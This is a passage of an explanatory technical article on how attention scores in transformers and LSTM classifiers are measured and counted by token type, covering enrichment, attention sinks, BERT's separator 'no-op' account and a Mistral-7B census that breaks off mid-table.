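# How attention heads distribute their scores across token types

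## Pairwise attention scores and how they are counted by token type

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current large language models. A transformer processes a text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. Each head updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. For each text, the head scores every pair of tokens to determine how much of each token's information to use in each update.

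Since about 2019, researchers have grouped these scores by token type to try to learn what the heads do. They have repeatedly found that much of the attention goes to full stops, commas, boundary markers and the first token of the text rather than to content words. How much they can learn about a head from this pattern depends on how they score each pair of tokens and how they add up the scores.

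Which pairs of tokens get scores depends on the model. An encoder such as BERT lets every token attend to every other, but a decoder such as GPT or Llama, which generates text from left to right, lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Both kinds may add special tokens that don't represent words. In BERT, [CLS] opens the input, [SEP] closes it, and another [SEP] separates the two texts when the input has two (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019, *What Does BERT Look At?*). The base-sized BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 grids of scores for each input.

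### One sentence through one head

Take "Rain fell." in an encoder, as three tokens: "Rain", "fell" and the full stop. (The special tokens can stay out of it for now, and the figures are invented.) The head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. Let "fell" be the query token, the one the head is updating. The head takes the dot product of its query vector with the key vector of each key token and divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. The result is the attention logit:

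$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With $d = 4$ and dot products of 2, 0 and 4, the logits for "Rain", "fell" and the full stop are 1, 0 and 2. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives attention weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Because the weights add up to one, a larger weight on the full stop leaves less for the words.

Last, the head adds up the value vectors in these proportions:

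$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

If the value vectors are (4, 0) for "Rain", (0, 2) for "fell" and (0.2, 0) for the full stop, the output is about (1.11, 0.18). The model adds this to the vector of "fell" and carries on. (A real head also passes its output through one more matrix; the value vectors here already include that step.)

In a decoder, "fell" would give no weight to the full stop, which comes after it. The model sets the logits of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, and the remaining weights become 0.73 for "Rain" and 0.27 for "fell".

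### Four numbers for one pair

The pair of "fell" and the full stop now has a logit of 2 and a weight of 0.67. It also has a contribution to the head's output and an effect on the model's final prediction. People use each of these four measures as "the" score of a pair, but the measures can rank the same pairs quite differently.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits within a row, which holds the keys of one query token, so a key can have a high logit and still get a low weight. A query token with logits of 5, 5 and 5 gives each key a weight of 0.33, half of what the full stop gets above with a logit of 2. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, notes that a query vector with a large norm produces high dot products with all keys, relevant or not. Lee therefore subtracts each row's average logit and calls the remainder an energy.

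The step from weight to contribution brings in the value vector. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much of the output each key token supplies along the output's own direction:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

A token's contribution is its weight multiplied by the relative length of its value vector and by that vector's alignment with the output. The contributions to one output sum to one, as the weights do, but a contribution is negative if the value vector points away from the output. The full stop contributes 0.67 × 0.18 × 0.99, or about 12%, while "Rain" contributes 86% despite receiving barely a quarter of the attention. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token draws very high weights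 but its value vectors are much shorter than the average of the other tokens'.

The effect on the prediction is harder to measure because it depends on everything downstream. Another head may write the opposite vector, or later layers may not use the direction in question. Clark and colleagues estimate the effect with a gradient, which is how fast BERT's training loss changes when one attention weight changes slightly. Cunningham and Cirone instead set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero in every layer and record the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. The two methods can disagree because the first measures the effect of a slight change and the second measures the effect of complete removal. Removal also affects a key token for all its query tokens at once, so it tests tokens more than pairs. The gradient is not independent of the contribution,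 because by the chain rule it equals the dot product of the value vector with the loss gradient at the head's output. A very short value vector therefore gives a small gradient whatever the head's function.

### Share, enrichment and the type-by-type table

To count by type, one labels every token as, say, special token, punctuation, function word or content word, and adds up the weights. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, define the share of a head's attention that goes to type $t$ as

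$$P(t) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{type}(j) = t]}{\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij}}$$

with the sums running over all texts in the sample. A share means little by itself, because a common type would collect a large one even from a head that spread its attention evenly. Enrichment corrects for this: it is the type's share of attention divided by its share of the available key tokens. A value of 1 means that the type gets what an indifferent head would give it.

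A share also combines the weights from all query tokens. A table with one row for each query type and one column for each key type separates them by type. Suppose that in "Rain fell." the weights from "Rain" to the three tokens, in order, are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, and those from the full stop are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90.

| Query type | Attention to content words | Attention to the full stop |
|---|---|---|
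| Content words | 41.5% | 58.5% |
| Full stop | 10% | 90% |

The full stop makes up one third of the tokens but receives 69% of the attention across all three query tokens, an enrichment of about 2.1. With only the content words as queries, the enrichment is 1.8. Part of the excess comes from the full stop attending to itself, which only the table shows.

The reverse count, the share of attention that comes *from* a type, is easy to misread. Each query token's attention weights sum to one, so this share equals the type's frequency in the text. Vig and Belinkov's shares by source varied only because they had first removed all attention to the first token, after which the rows no longer summed to one. In the early layers, where heads give the first token little attention, their figures reduce to word frequencies.

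### Punctuation in recurrent classifiers

Enrichment can also be measured in models that aren't transformers. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) counted attention by part of speech in classifiers built on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and carries a running state. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and the classifier predicts from the average. When the model sorts Yelp and Amazon reviews into positive and negative, there is no query token, so each text has one row of weights. For QQP, a set of paired questions from Quora, the model decides whether two questions are paraphrases, and the final state of one question serves as the query for the other.

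| Dataset | Punctuation's share of tokens | Share of attention | Enrichment | Share after retraining | Enrichment after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 11.0% | 28.6% | 2.6 | 3.1% | 0.3 |
| Amazon | 10.5% | 34.0% | 3.2 | 13.8% | 1.3 |
| QQP | 11.6% | 23.0% | 2.0 | 3.4% | 0.3 |

So an excess of attention on punctuation is not peculiar to transformers. (How general it is among LSTMs is less clear. Mohankumar and colleagues worked with twelve datasets, report the pattern for "several", and give these figures for three.)

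To explain this, they measured how closely the states of a text align with their mean. The average cosine ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets, compared with at most 0.30 for randomly oriented vectors. When the vectors in an average are nearly alike, changing their weights hardly changes the result, and randomly shuffling the attention weights did leave the output almost unchanged on several datasets. This is a second reason, besides short value vectors, that a pair can have a high weight and little effect. The full stop's state may be substantial, but giving its weight to any other token's state would produce nearly the same output.

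The retrained model in the last two columns is an LSTM with an added penalty for similar states. Attention to punctuation fell sharply, while accuracy barely changed (95.6% to 95.4% on Yelp, 93.7% to 92.9% on Amazon, 78.7% to 78.4% on QQP). The original models evidently did not need that attention, but this doesn't show that they made no use of it, because the penalty changed the states as well as the weights. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the original states may have summarised the whole context instead of their own words. A state at a full stop would then contain information about much more than the full stop. A token type only labels a position and doesn't describe what the vector there contains, and this caution also applies to transformers, whose vectors mix in context from layer to layer.

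### Choices that change a count

Summing attention over the tokens of a type gives the type's total share, while averaging gives the attention per token. Clark and colleagues used segments that were mostly 128 tokens long and contained two [SEP] tokens, so an even spread would give those two about 1/64 of the attention together. A head that gave them half would show an enrichment of 32, meaning 32 times their even share. In the same head, content words might receive most of the other half in total, even though each received very little.

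Some methods then rescale the result. *Integral Transformer* (2025) sorts tokens into four groups with an automatic part-of-speech tagger, putting special tokens and punctuation in one group, and averages the attention over query tokens and over 1,600 samples. It then applies a softmax across the four group scores so that they sum to one. The softmax shrinks the differences between groups, so ordinary shares of 70, 20, 8 and 2% become about 38, 23, 20 and 19%. The resulting figures can be used to rank the groups, but they can't be read as shares of attention.

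Many studies leave out special tokens and count only attention between words. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, argues that conclusions from such counts are not warranted if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs. Dropping tokens also changes the total from which percentages are calculated. In GPT-2 small, the first token received 57% of the attention on average. Vig and Belinkov excluded it as uninformative, on the view that heads attend to it by default when nothing elsewhere is relevant, so their percentages describe only the remaining 43%. For some heads the first token received more than 97%, which means their part-of-speech profiles are based on less than 3% of their attention.

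OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models leave a similar gap by design. Each head has an extra learned logit that belongs to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the probability assigned to this logit without rescaling the rest, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that these models also alternate full-attention layers with layers in which each token attends only to a local window. In the local layers, the first token is often outside the window, and a count of enrichment must then leave it out of the denominator.

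In a decoder, early tokens have an advantage in summed attention regardless of their type. In a text of $n$ tokens, the token at position $j$ is visible to $n - j + 1$ query tokens, so the first token is visible to all of them and the last to only one (*VidLaDA*, 2026). *AhaKV* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all visible keys in a row have the same expected weight, expected summed attention falls with position. With four tokens, the first would then collect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 2.08, on average, and the last 0.25. Because of this bias, a memory-saving method that ranked the tokens of a 3,600-token text by summed attention in a LLaMA2 head discarded a disproportionate number of those beyond position 1,500.

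Dividing by the number of query tokens that can attend to each key only partly solves the problem, because early rows are short and their weights are large (0.52 against 0.25 in the same example). The *AhaKV* correction sums over only the most recent query tokens. *LayerCake* (2025) uses only the first token of the model's answer, which can attend to the whole question. For a count over all query tokens, the fair baseline is an even spread over the visible keys, calculated for each row.

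However, the first token gets more attention than its position alone explains. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes an attention sink as "disproportionate, content-independent attention on the first token". *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, uses the term for any token that receives very high attention but carries little information of its own, including [SEP] and [CLS] in BERT. Under the usual test, from the 2024 study of LLaMA3-8B and other decoders, a head counts as a sink head if the first token's weight, averaged over all query tokens, exceeds 0.3. In a 64-token text, an even spread would give an average of 0.07, so the threshold is about four times what position explains. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses the same threshold for a family of models without ordinary attention.

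The survey gives another rule, under which a token is a sink if its summed attention is more than some large multiple of the average token's, for example 1,000 times. When rows sum to one, that average is exactly 1, so with a multiple of 1,000, no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can contain a sink. Sink counts from the two rules are not comparable.

Tokenizers split rare words into pieces, and this affects about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data. Clark and colleagues sum the attention *to* a word's pieces and average the attention *from* them, which keeps each row's total at one. Vig and Belinkov give every piece the tag of the whole word. The two methods may give a token type the same share of attention but a different enrichment. For example, if a text has 90 words and 10 punctuation marks, and punctuation receives 20% of the attention, its enrichment is 2.0 when whole words are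 counted. If the 90 words are split into 110 pieces and each piece is counted, the enrichment is 2.4.

Averaging over heads can hide individual heads that attend heavily to one token type. In GPT-2 small, nouns received 21% of the attention on average over all heads, but 43% in one head of layer 9. Vig and Belinkov counted 16 parts of speech, and for 13 of them, at least one head gave the type more than double its average share.

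## BERT: separators in the attention map, words in the head outputs

Much of the later work on separators goes back to one measurement of attention in BERT. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each made of two consecutive paragraphs, through BERT-base and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads.

Heads in the early layers attended most to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the deep layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the two [SEP] tokens, which would have received 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. But four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, five gave more than half to the next one, and some heads in the lower layers spread theirs so broadly that no word got more than about 10%.

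This pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Clark and colleagues found a similar one in uncased BERT, a version that ignores capital letters. *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (2021) also reports heavy attention to special tokens and punctuation in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

To explain why the heads favour these tokens, Clark and colleagues point out that [CLS] and [SEP] appear in every input and are never masked in BERT's training, which hides other tokens and has the model guess them. Full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data after "the". But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because "the" is more common than either and isn't among the tokens they found the heads favouring.

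An average over 1,000 texts can also mislead, because a few texts with extreme values can pull it up. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, found such skewed distributions when they computed the enrichment separately for each text. They therefore assign a head to a token type only if its mean enrichment is significantly above a chosen threshold, such as 3. With two [SEP] tokens among 128, a threshold of 3 corresponds to just under 5% of a head's attention, so a head classed as a [SEP] head may still give 95% of its attention to other tokens.

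### The argument for a no-op

Every row of attention weights sums to one, so a head must always attend to something. Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT's heads attend to [SEP] as a "no-op" when their function doesn't apply to the query token. When [SEP] is itself the query token, it gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that [SEP] collects information about its segment for other heads to read, because [SEP] would then be expected to attend broadly over the segment.

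For comparison, [CLS] does seem to gather information in the last layer. BERT uses its vector to predict whether the second paragraph really follows the first, and the attention from [CLS] in that layer has an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as attention spread evenly over 49 tokens.

The 90% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a share of weight and not of output. Suppose a word's value vector has length 1 and that of [SEP] has length 0.1. Then 90% of the weight would add a vector of length 0.09, while the remaining 10% would add one of length 0.10 if it fell on words whose value vectors point the same way. More than half of what [SEP] takes in would then come from the words of the segment. The no-op account also needs the value vectors at [SEP] to be short, so the stronger the evidence that they are, the less the 90% rules out.

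Their next piece of evidence is head 10 of layer 8 (head 8-10), which attends to the verb when the query token is its direct object. It picks the right word 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places back. (The percentage leaves out [SEP] and [CLS] as candidates, which according to Clark and colleagues makes little difference for most heads.) When the query token isn't a noun, the head mostly attends to [SEP], as one would expect if its function is to match direct objects with their verbs and the token isn't an object.

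The claim that heads attend to [SEP] when their function doesn't apply is the most intuitive part of the argument, but it has the least evidence. It rests on reading attention maps of example sentences, and checking it requires knowing what a head's function is. Nine heads account for all the grammatical relations in Clark and colleagues' table, and a tenth handles coreference (finding the earlier mention of the same person or thing). For the other 134 heads, nobody can check whether [SEP] gets the attention exactly when their function doesn't apply.

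Even a clear pattern in a head's attention weights may be a poor guide to what the head does. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, tested this in an encoder built on ModernBERT, a newer model of the same family. Their model chooses between answer options, each consisting of a name and a description, and tends to follow the name when the two conflict. For each of its 448 heads, they measured the attention to the option's name, then replaced the head's output with its average to see how much the preference for the name weakened. The rank correlation between a head's attention to the name and this weakening was 0.01. Over groups of four layers it was 0.73, although there were only 13 groups and they overlapped. The test used synthetic questions and concerned names, not separators, but it is a reason not to take head 8-10's pattern as proof of its function.

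### What a small gradient shows

To measure how much attention to [SEP] matters for BERT's predictions, Clark and colleagues used the gradient of the training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] become very small. They conclude that attending more or less to [SEP] doesn't substantially change BERT's outputs.

This gradient equals $g_i \cdot v_j$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at query token $i$, and $v_j$ is the value vector of key token $j$. All key tokens in a row share the same $g_i$, so if [SEP] has a smaller gradient than the words in its row, its value vector must either be short or point in a direction that hardly affects the loss. The gradients therefore support one half of the no-op account, namely that what [SEP] itself passes on matters little.

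The other half is about what happens when a head attends to [SEP] *instead of* something else, and here the gradient for [SEP] is the wrong number to look at. An attention weight can't change alone, because the row has to sum to one. Moving a small amount of weight $\varepsilon$ from [SEP] to a word $w$ changes the loss by about

$$\varepsilon \, g_i \cdot (v_w - v_{\text{SEP}})$$

If the value vector of [SEP] is close to zero, this is just the effect of adding $\varepsilon$ to the word, and that effect may be large.

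"Rain fell." shows how much a gradient-based estimate can differ from the actual effect of blocking attention. The head gave "Rain", "fell" and the full stop weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, with value vectors (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0.2, 0). Suppose the loss rises by 1 for every unit of the output's first coordinate. The gradients for the three weights are then 4, 0 and 0.2, so attention to the full stop looks unimportant, and removing its weight of 0.67 should lower the loss by 0.13. But if the head can no longer attend to the full stop, the softmax redistributes that weight to the words. The first coordinate then goes from 1.11 to 2.92, and the loss rises by 1.8.

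All of this is consistent with the no-op account, since a head that attends to [SEP] to add nothing would behave this way. But the small gradients don't show that attending less to [SEP] would change little. That depends on the gradients for the words that would get the weight instead. Integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from zero to the actual weight, would at least cover larger changes.

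### Stripes, and what happens without them

In an attention map with one row per query token and one column per key token, a head in which most query tokens attend mainly to [SEP] produces a vertical stripe. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted about 400 maps by eye into five patterns: vertical stripes, a diagonal (attention to neighbouring tokens), both together, blocks (attention within one of two sentences) and everything else. The maps came from BERT models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on a particular task, such as detecting paraphrases, and 30% of them showed the vertical pattern. The researchers then trained a small image classifier on these labels and used it to sort many more maps. The "everything else" class, which they consider the most likely to hold linguistic information, made up 32% to 61% of these maps, depending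 on the task.

They had expected some of the stripes to fall on words that mattered for the task, such as negations in a task about contradiction. To test this, they added up the attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects, negation words and special tokens, but not punctuation. Among these types, the stripes fell almost entirely on [CLS] and [SEP], with [CLS] ahead in earlier layers and [SEP] in later ones, as in Clark and colleagues' count. Some heads attended more to nouns or negations after fine-tuning, but the weights were negligible next to those of the special tokens. When they inspected the last layer's [CLS] row by hand, the largest weights went to punctuation in three of the tasks and to [SEP] in the others.

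Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled heads by setting every attention weight to $1/L$ in a text of $L$ tokens. A head disabled this way can't perform a no-op, because it adds the average of all value vectors to every token. If BERT depended on each head's ability to add nothing, disabling any head should reduce accuracy. Disabling some heads did hurt performance, but for every task there were others that improved it when disabled, by up to 1.2 points. Disabling the whole first layer improved one task by 3.2 points. These results suggest that no single head's no-op is essential. They are weaker evidence about all the no-ops together, and later layers may be able to discount the average because it is the same for every query token.

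The account can also be tested by giving the heads a different way to add nothing. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort came to this in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) because BERT has a few extremely large activations, called outliers, which make it hard to store the model's numbers at low precision. After fine-tuning BERT on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they found that over 97% of these outliers were at [SEP], full stops and commas. The head tied to the dimension with the most outliers gave almost all of its attention to the same tokens, and their value vectors were small, so it added almost nothing. On some inputs it gave part of its attention to other tokens and updated only some of the vectors.

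They attribute the outliers to the softmax. A weight of exactly zero would need an infinite gap between logits, and even a weight of 0.999 on one of 128 tokens needs a gap of nearly 12 if the other logits are equal. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart, and the large activations in the previous layer make such gaps possible.

To remove the pressure, they trained BERT from scratch with a softmax that they stretched slightly and cut off at zero and one. In the best setting, any weight below about 0.03 becomes exactly zero, so a head can add nothing by spreading its attention evenly over 128 tokens, without using [SEP]. The largest activation fell from 735 to 20, and BERT predicted hidden words slightly better (a perplexity of 4.41 instead of 4.49). This is the best evidence for the no-op account in BERT, because it comes from changing the model rather than reading its weights.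 It is somewhat indirect, since the experiment measured the outliers that the account predicts, not why heads attend to [SEP].

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, removed the outliers from a finished model instead. They set two of the 768 dimensions to zero in every layer. In their example text, the vertical stripes disappeared from the attention maps of layer 10, and accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Removing two random dimensions changed nothing. The drop in accuracy may have little to do with attention to separators, because the two dimensions feed into everything else that the layers compute. Puccetti and colleagues offer the link between attention and the lost accuracy as a hypothesis.

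They also tested the idea that frequency makes a token attractive, by training three smaller BERT models on different versions of the data. One had [SEP] after every sentence. Another had roughly a tenth as many [SEP] tokens, and in the last they replaced many common words with rare ones. Removing the most damaging outlier cost 12.7, 31.8 and 2.4 points of accuracy respectively. The last figure fits the frequency explanation, although that model was also worse to begin with. The middle one doesn't obviously fit, because making [SEP] much rarer made the remaining outlier *more* important. (They suggest that a model with only one such dimension relies on it more.)

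Su and colleagues list the no-op account among the standard explanations of attention sinks. For BERT, there is fairly good evidence that heads need some way to add little or nothing. The evidence that a given head attends to [SEP] exactly when its function doesn't apply comes mainly from the attention maps of head 8-10.

### From the attention map to the outputs

If the separators pass on little, then the attention map, which they dominate, poorly reflects what the heads produce. One can correct the attention weights with the length of the value vectors, or look at the outputs directly. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) examined the outputs of the 12-layer BERT in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, published in *Physica A* in March 2026.

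Their attention maps mostly agree with the earlier ones. [CLS] draws the most attention in the first layers, and nearly all heads in the last layers attend to full stops and commas. They describe attention in layer 6 as concentrated near the diagonal, whereas Clark and colleagues found more than half of it on [SEP]. It is hard to say whether the two results conflict, because they show maps without giving each token type's share of attention, and their example input has one [SEP] while Clark and colleagues' had two.

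They also noticed that when one adds up the maps of many texts, the stripes vanish and only the diagonal remains. This happens because full stops stand in different places in different texts, so their columns blur, while every token's neighbours are always next to it. Anyone who averages attention maps by position will therefore miss the separators, and has to sort the tokens by type first to see them.

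For the outputs, they took texts of exactly 128 tokens. A head produces a vector of 64 numbers for each token, and they computed the dot product of every pair of these vectors. The result is a 128 × 128 matrix, like the attention map, but symmetric:

$$S_{ij} = o_i \cdot o_j$$

They call $S_{ij}$ the context similarity of tokens $i$ and $j$. (They set the diagonal to zero, because a vector's dot product with itself is its squared length.)

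To compare the attention map with the similarity matrix, Halevi and colleagues first located the separators. They summed each column of the attention map, divided the sums by the largest, and marked every token that scored above 0.3. The exact threshold hardly matters, because most columns fall below 0.1 and there is a large gap between 0.1 and 0.6. They then drew lines at the marked tokens on both axes of the similarity matrix, dividing it into rectangles. High similarities collected in some of these, most often in the squares along the diagonal, where both tokens lie between the same separators. They don't give a separate cut-off for what counts as a high similarity.

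The strongest pairs differ greatly from the attention map. Halevi and colleagues list them for three heads of the last layer and one text, a passage about policing at British airports. None of the 35 pairs listed includes a full stop, a comma, [CLS] or [SEP]. A hand count of the pairs gives the following.

| Head | Pairs | Same word or another form of it | Both tokens in one sentence | Examples |
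|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 | "major" and "major", "police" and "policing", "saw" and "deployed" |
| 7 | 18 | 0 | 13 | "central" and "government", "government" and "act" |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | "airport" and "airport", "in" and "in", "from" and "to" |

Head 8 links repeated words across the whole text. Its first pair joins "airport" at position 1 to "airport" at position 109. Head 7 links different content words, mostly within a sentence, and head 5 does some of both. Of the 35 pairs, 21 (60%) fall within one sentence, compared with 26% for randomly chosen pairs of tokens from this text. However, Halevi and colleagues picked these heads as examples, and many of the pairs share a token.

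Their larger counts are less striking than the examples. The heads may well prefer nearby tokens, but the two figures they report don't establish it. Over 20,000 texts, they measured the distance between the tokens in each strong pair, for every head of the last layer. The average was below 50 positions in every head except head 8. They describe this as a preference for short distances, but two random positions out of 128 are 43 apart on average. They also report that more than 33% of strong pairs fall within one sentence, and argue that this must come from training, since a text has only three or four sentences. With three sentences of equal length, chance alone gives 33%, and uneven lengths push it higher. The medians and the shape of each head's distribution would be better evidence than these bounds.

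### Why similar outputs are not a link between two tokens

It would be natural to read a strong pair in this matrix as a pair that the head connects, as if the head had matched one "airport" to the other. To see why this doesn't follow, one can write out the two outputs as weighted sums of value vectors:

$$o_i \cdot o_j = \Big(\sum_a \alpha_{ia} v_a\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_b \alpha_{jb} v_b\Big) = \sum_a \sum_b \alpha_{ia}\,\alpha_{jb}\,(v_a \cdot v_b)$$

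Here $a$ and $b$ each run over all 128 key tokens, so the similarity of one pair is a sum of 16,384 terms. The weight that $i$ gives to $j$ appears in 128 of them and the weight that $j$ gives to $i$ in another 128, with one term in common. The other 16,129 terms depend only on the weights that $i$ gives to tokens other than $j$ and that $j$ gives to tokens other than $i$, so two tokens can have very similar outputs without attending to each other.

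This happens most simply when both attend to the same separator. If $i$ and $j$ each give a weight of 0.9 to the full stop $s$, the sum contains the term $0.81\,\lVert v_s \rVert^2$, whatever the two words are. Suppose each gives its remaining 0.1 to the same word, whose value vector has length 1 and is at right angles to that of the full stop. That word contributes 0.01. If the full stop's value vector also has length 1, the full stop supplies 99% of the similarity. If that vector has length 0.1, the full stop contributes 0.008, and the word supplies slightly more than half of the similarity.

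The two findings in BERT's last layer, separators in the attention map and words in the similarity matrix, are compatible. If the separators' value vectors are short, their large weights add little to the double sum, and the small weights on words determine which pairs stand out. If the vectors are not short, they raise the similarity of every pair of tokens that attend to the separators, and the strong pairs are those that rise above this shared background. The matrix alone doesn't show which case holds. *A Primer in BERTology* cites a related finding that the vectors BERT's layers produce lie in a narrow cone, so even two random words have a high cosine similarity. Subtracting the average output before taking dot products would remove a background that all tokens share.

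The similar outputs of repeated words are also easy to explain. Two occurrences of "airport" enter the model with the same word vector and differ only in position. As long as their vectors stay close, they produce similar queries, attend to similar tokens and get similar outputs, even if neither attends to the other. But head 8's pairs do suggest that its outputs depend more on which word a token is than on its position, which distinguishes it from head 7.

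The length of the output vectors also affects their dot products. Halevi and colleagues deliberately left the vectors unnormalised to see which are the most influential. A token with a long output vector therefore has high dot products with every token whose output points in roughly the same direction, much as a long query vector raises a whole row of logits. They also found that most of a head's strong pairs include one particular token, usually a different one for each head. In the example text, the "airport" at position 109 is in five of head 8's eight pairs, and "1974" is in seven of head 7's eighteen. They conclude that each head specialises in a token and builds its pairs around it, but one long output vector per head would produce the same pattern.

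A high entry in the matrix therefore describes a relation between two outputs and doesn't measure what token $j$ contributes to token $i$. That contribution is the single term $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ in the output of $i$.

### Heads that recognise subsets of words

In a companion study from the same group, *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested which words each head helps to predict. They trained a six-layer BERT on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, froze it up to the attention heads of the last layer, and trained a classifier to predict masked tokens from the 768 numbers those twelve heads produce. Then they set all the classifier's inputs to zero except the 64 from one head and counted the tokens it still predicted correctly at least once. They repeated this with groups of heads.

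| Heads left on | Tokens guessed at least once | Average accuracy on those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 9,867 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 18,061 | 20.9% |
| 12 | 23,188 | 36.5% |

Each head thus covers a subset of the vocabulary. Together, the twelve subsets contain 13,243 tokens, far fewer than the heads recognise when they work jointly. Rosner and colleagues explain the division by the random starting values of the weights, since nothing in the training assigns particular words to particular heads. (If all heads of a layer started out identical and the training involved no randomness, they would stay identical.)

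The test gives some support to the idea that head outputs carry information about words, but it doesn't connect that information to attention, because Rosner and colleagues didn't record which tokens the heads attended to. "Guessed correctly at least once" is also a lenient criterion. They didn't retrain the classifier after removing most of its input, so the low accuracy of a single head is partly due to the classifier having been trained on all twelve.

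The head is probably also the wrong unit here. Rosner and colleagues got almost the same results whether they kept a random selection of the 768 numbers from all twelve heads or an equally large selection from one head. Even a single number was enough to guess about four tokens. Any group of outputs seems to cover some subset of words, so finding such a subset for one head is weak evidence that the head has its own vocabulary.

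## Large decoder models: where the attention goes by token type

Decoders show a vertical stripe like BERT's, but it usually falls on the first token. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) gives an early example from GPT-2. With the input "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", many heads gave all their attention to "The". The paper calls this a null pattern, offers an explanation similar to the no-op account, and suggests that models might benefit from a dedicated null position.

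Vig and Belinkov then measured the pattern over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, which gave the 57% average for the first token. In a sentence of 28 tokens, about the average in their data, an even spread would give the first token 14%. After removing this attention, they found that heads favouring the same part of speech are concentrated at similar depths. The top five heads for proper nouns are all in the last three layers, and the top five for determiners such as "the" are all in the first four. When the query token is a comma, head 2 of layer 11 attends to the place name before it (as in "Marietta, Georgia"), probably because the model has to predict the state or country next.

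Xiao, Tian and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), they also found that adding a placeholder token as a dedicated sink during training can improve performance. This token is similar to the null position proposed in 2019.

The first token's share of attention seems to depend more on its position than on its type. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that models without a start marker, a token that opens every text, also have a sink at the first position. In Mistral and LLaMA models, the sink disappears when the input is just the first token repeated, because the copies have identical vectors, so nothing distinguishes the first one. A study that counts the start marker as punctuation therefore includes an effect of position in punctuation's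 share.

### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026) made the most detailed recent count, in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, by recording the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages from four novels. Each passage had 2,048 tokens, and the count covered 102,400 query tokens in total.

Oskin first sets aside the attention to sinks, defined here as the start marker, the first 64 positions of each passage, all newlines, and any other token that receives more than 5% of the passage's attention. Together they receive 59.8% of the attention, with a peak of 84% in layer 2 and only 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13. This definition covers much more than the first token, so the figure isn't a first-token share. It also removes some tokens because they get a lot of attention, so a name that many heads attend to could count as a sink. Counting all newlines as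 sinks is doubtful too, because at layer 2 the first newline's vector is 712 times as long as the median token's (the start marker's is 614 times as long), but later newlines have vectors of ordinary length.

Most heads rarely put nearly all their attention on sinks. The median head puts at least 90% of its attention there for only 3.8% of query tokens, and three quarters of the heads do so for at most 22.6%. Even if the remaining quarter did so for every query token, these cases could account for only about 32 of the 60 percentage points of attention that go to sinks. Much of the attention to sinks must therefore come from query tokens for which the head puts more than 10% of its attention elsewhere. If attending to sinks is a no-op, it is often a partial one that reduces the head's output without turning it off.

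Oskin sorts the rest of the attention into twelve operations, plus a remainder for distant function tokens. In the following table, induction means attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. For example, if the current token is "Mr" and "Mr Brown" appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to "Brown".

| Key token | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The query token itself | 7.2% |
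| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
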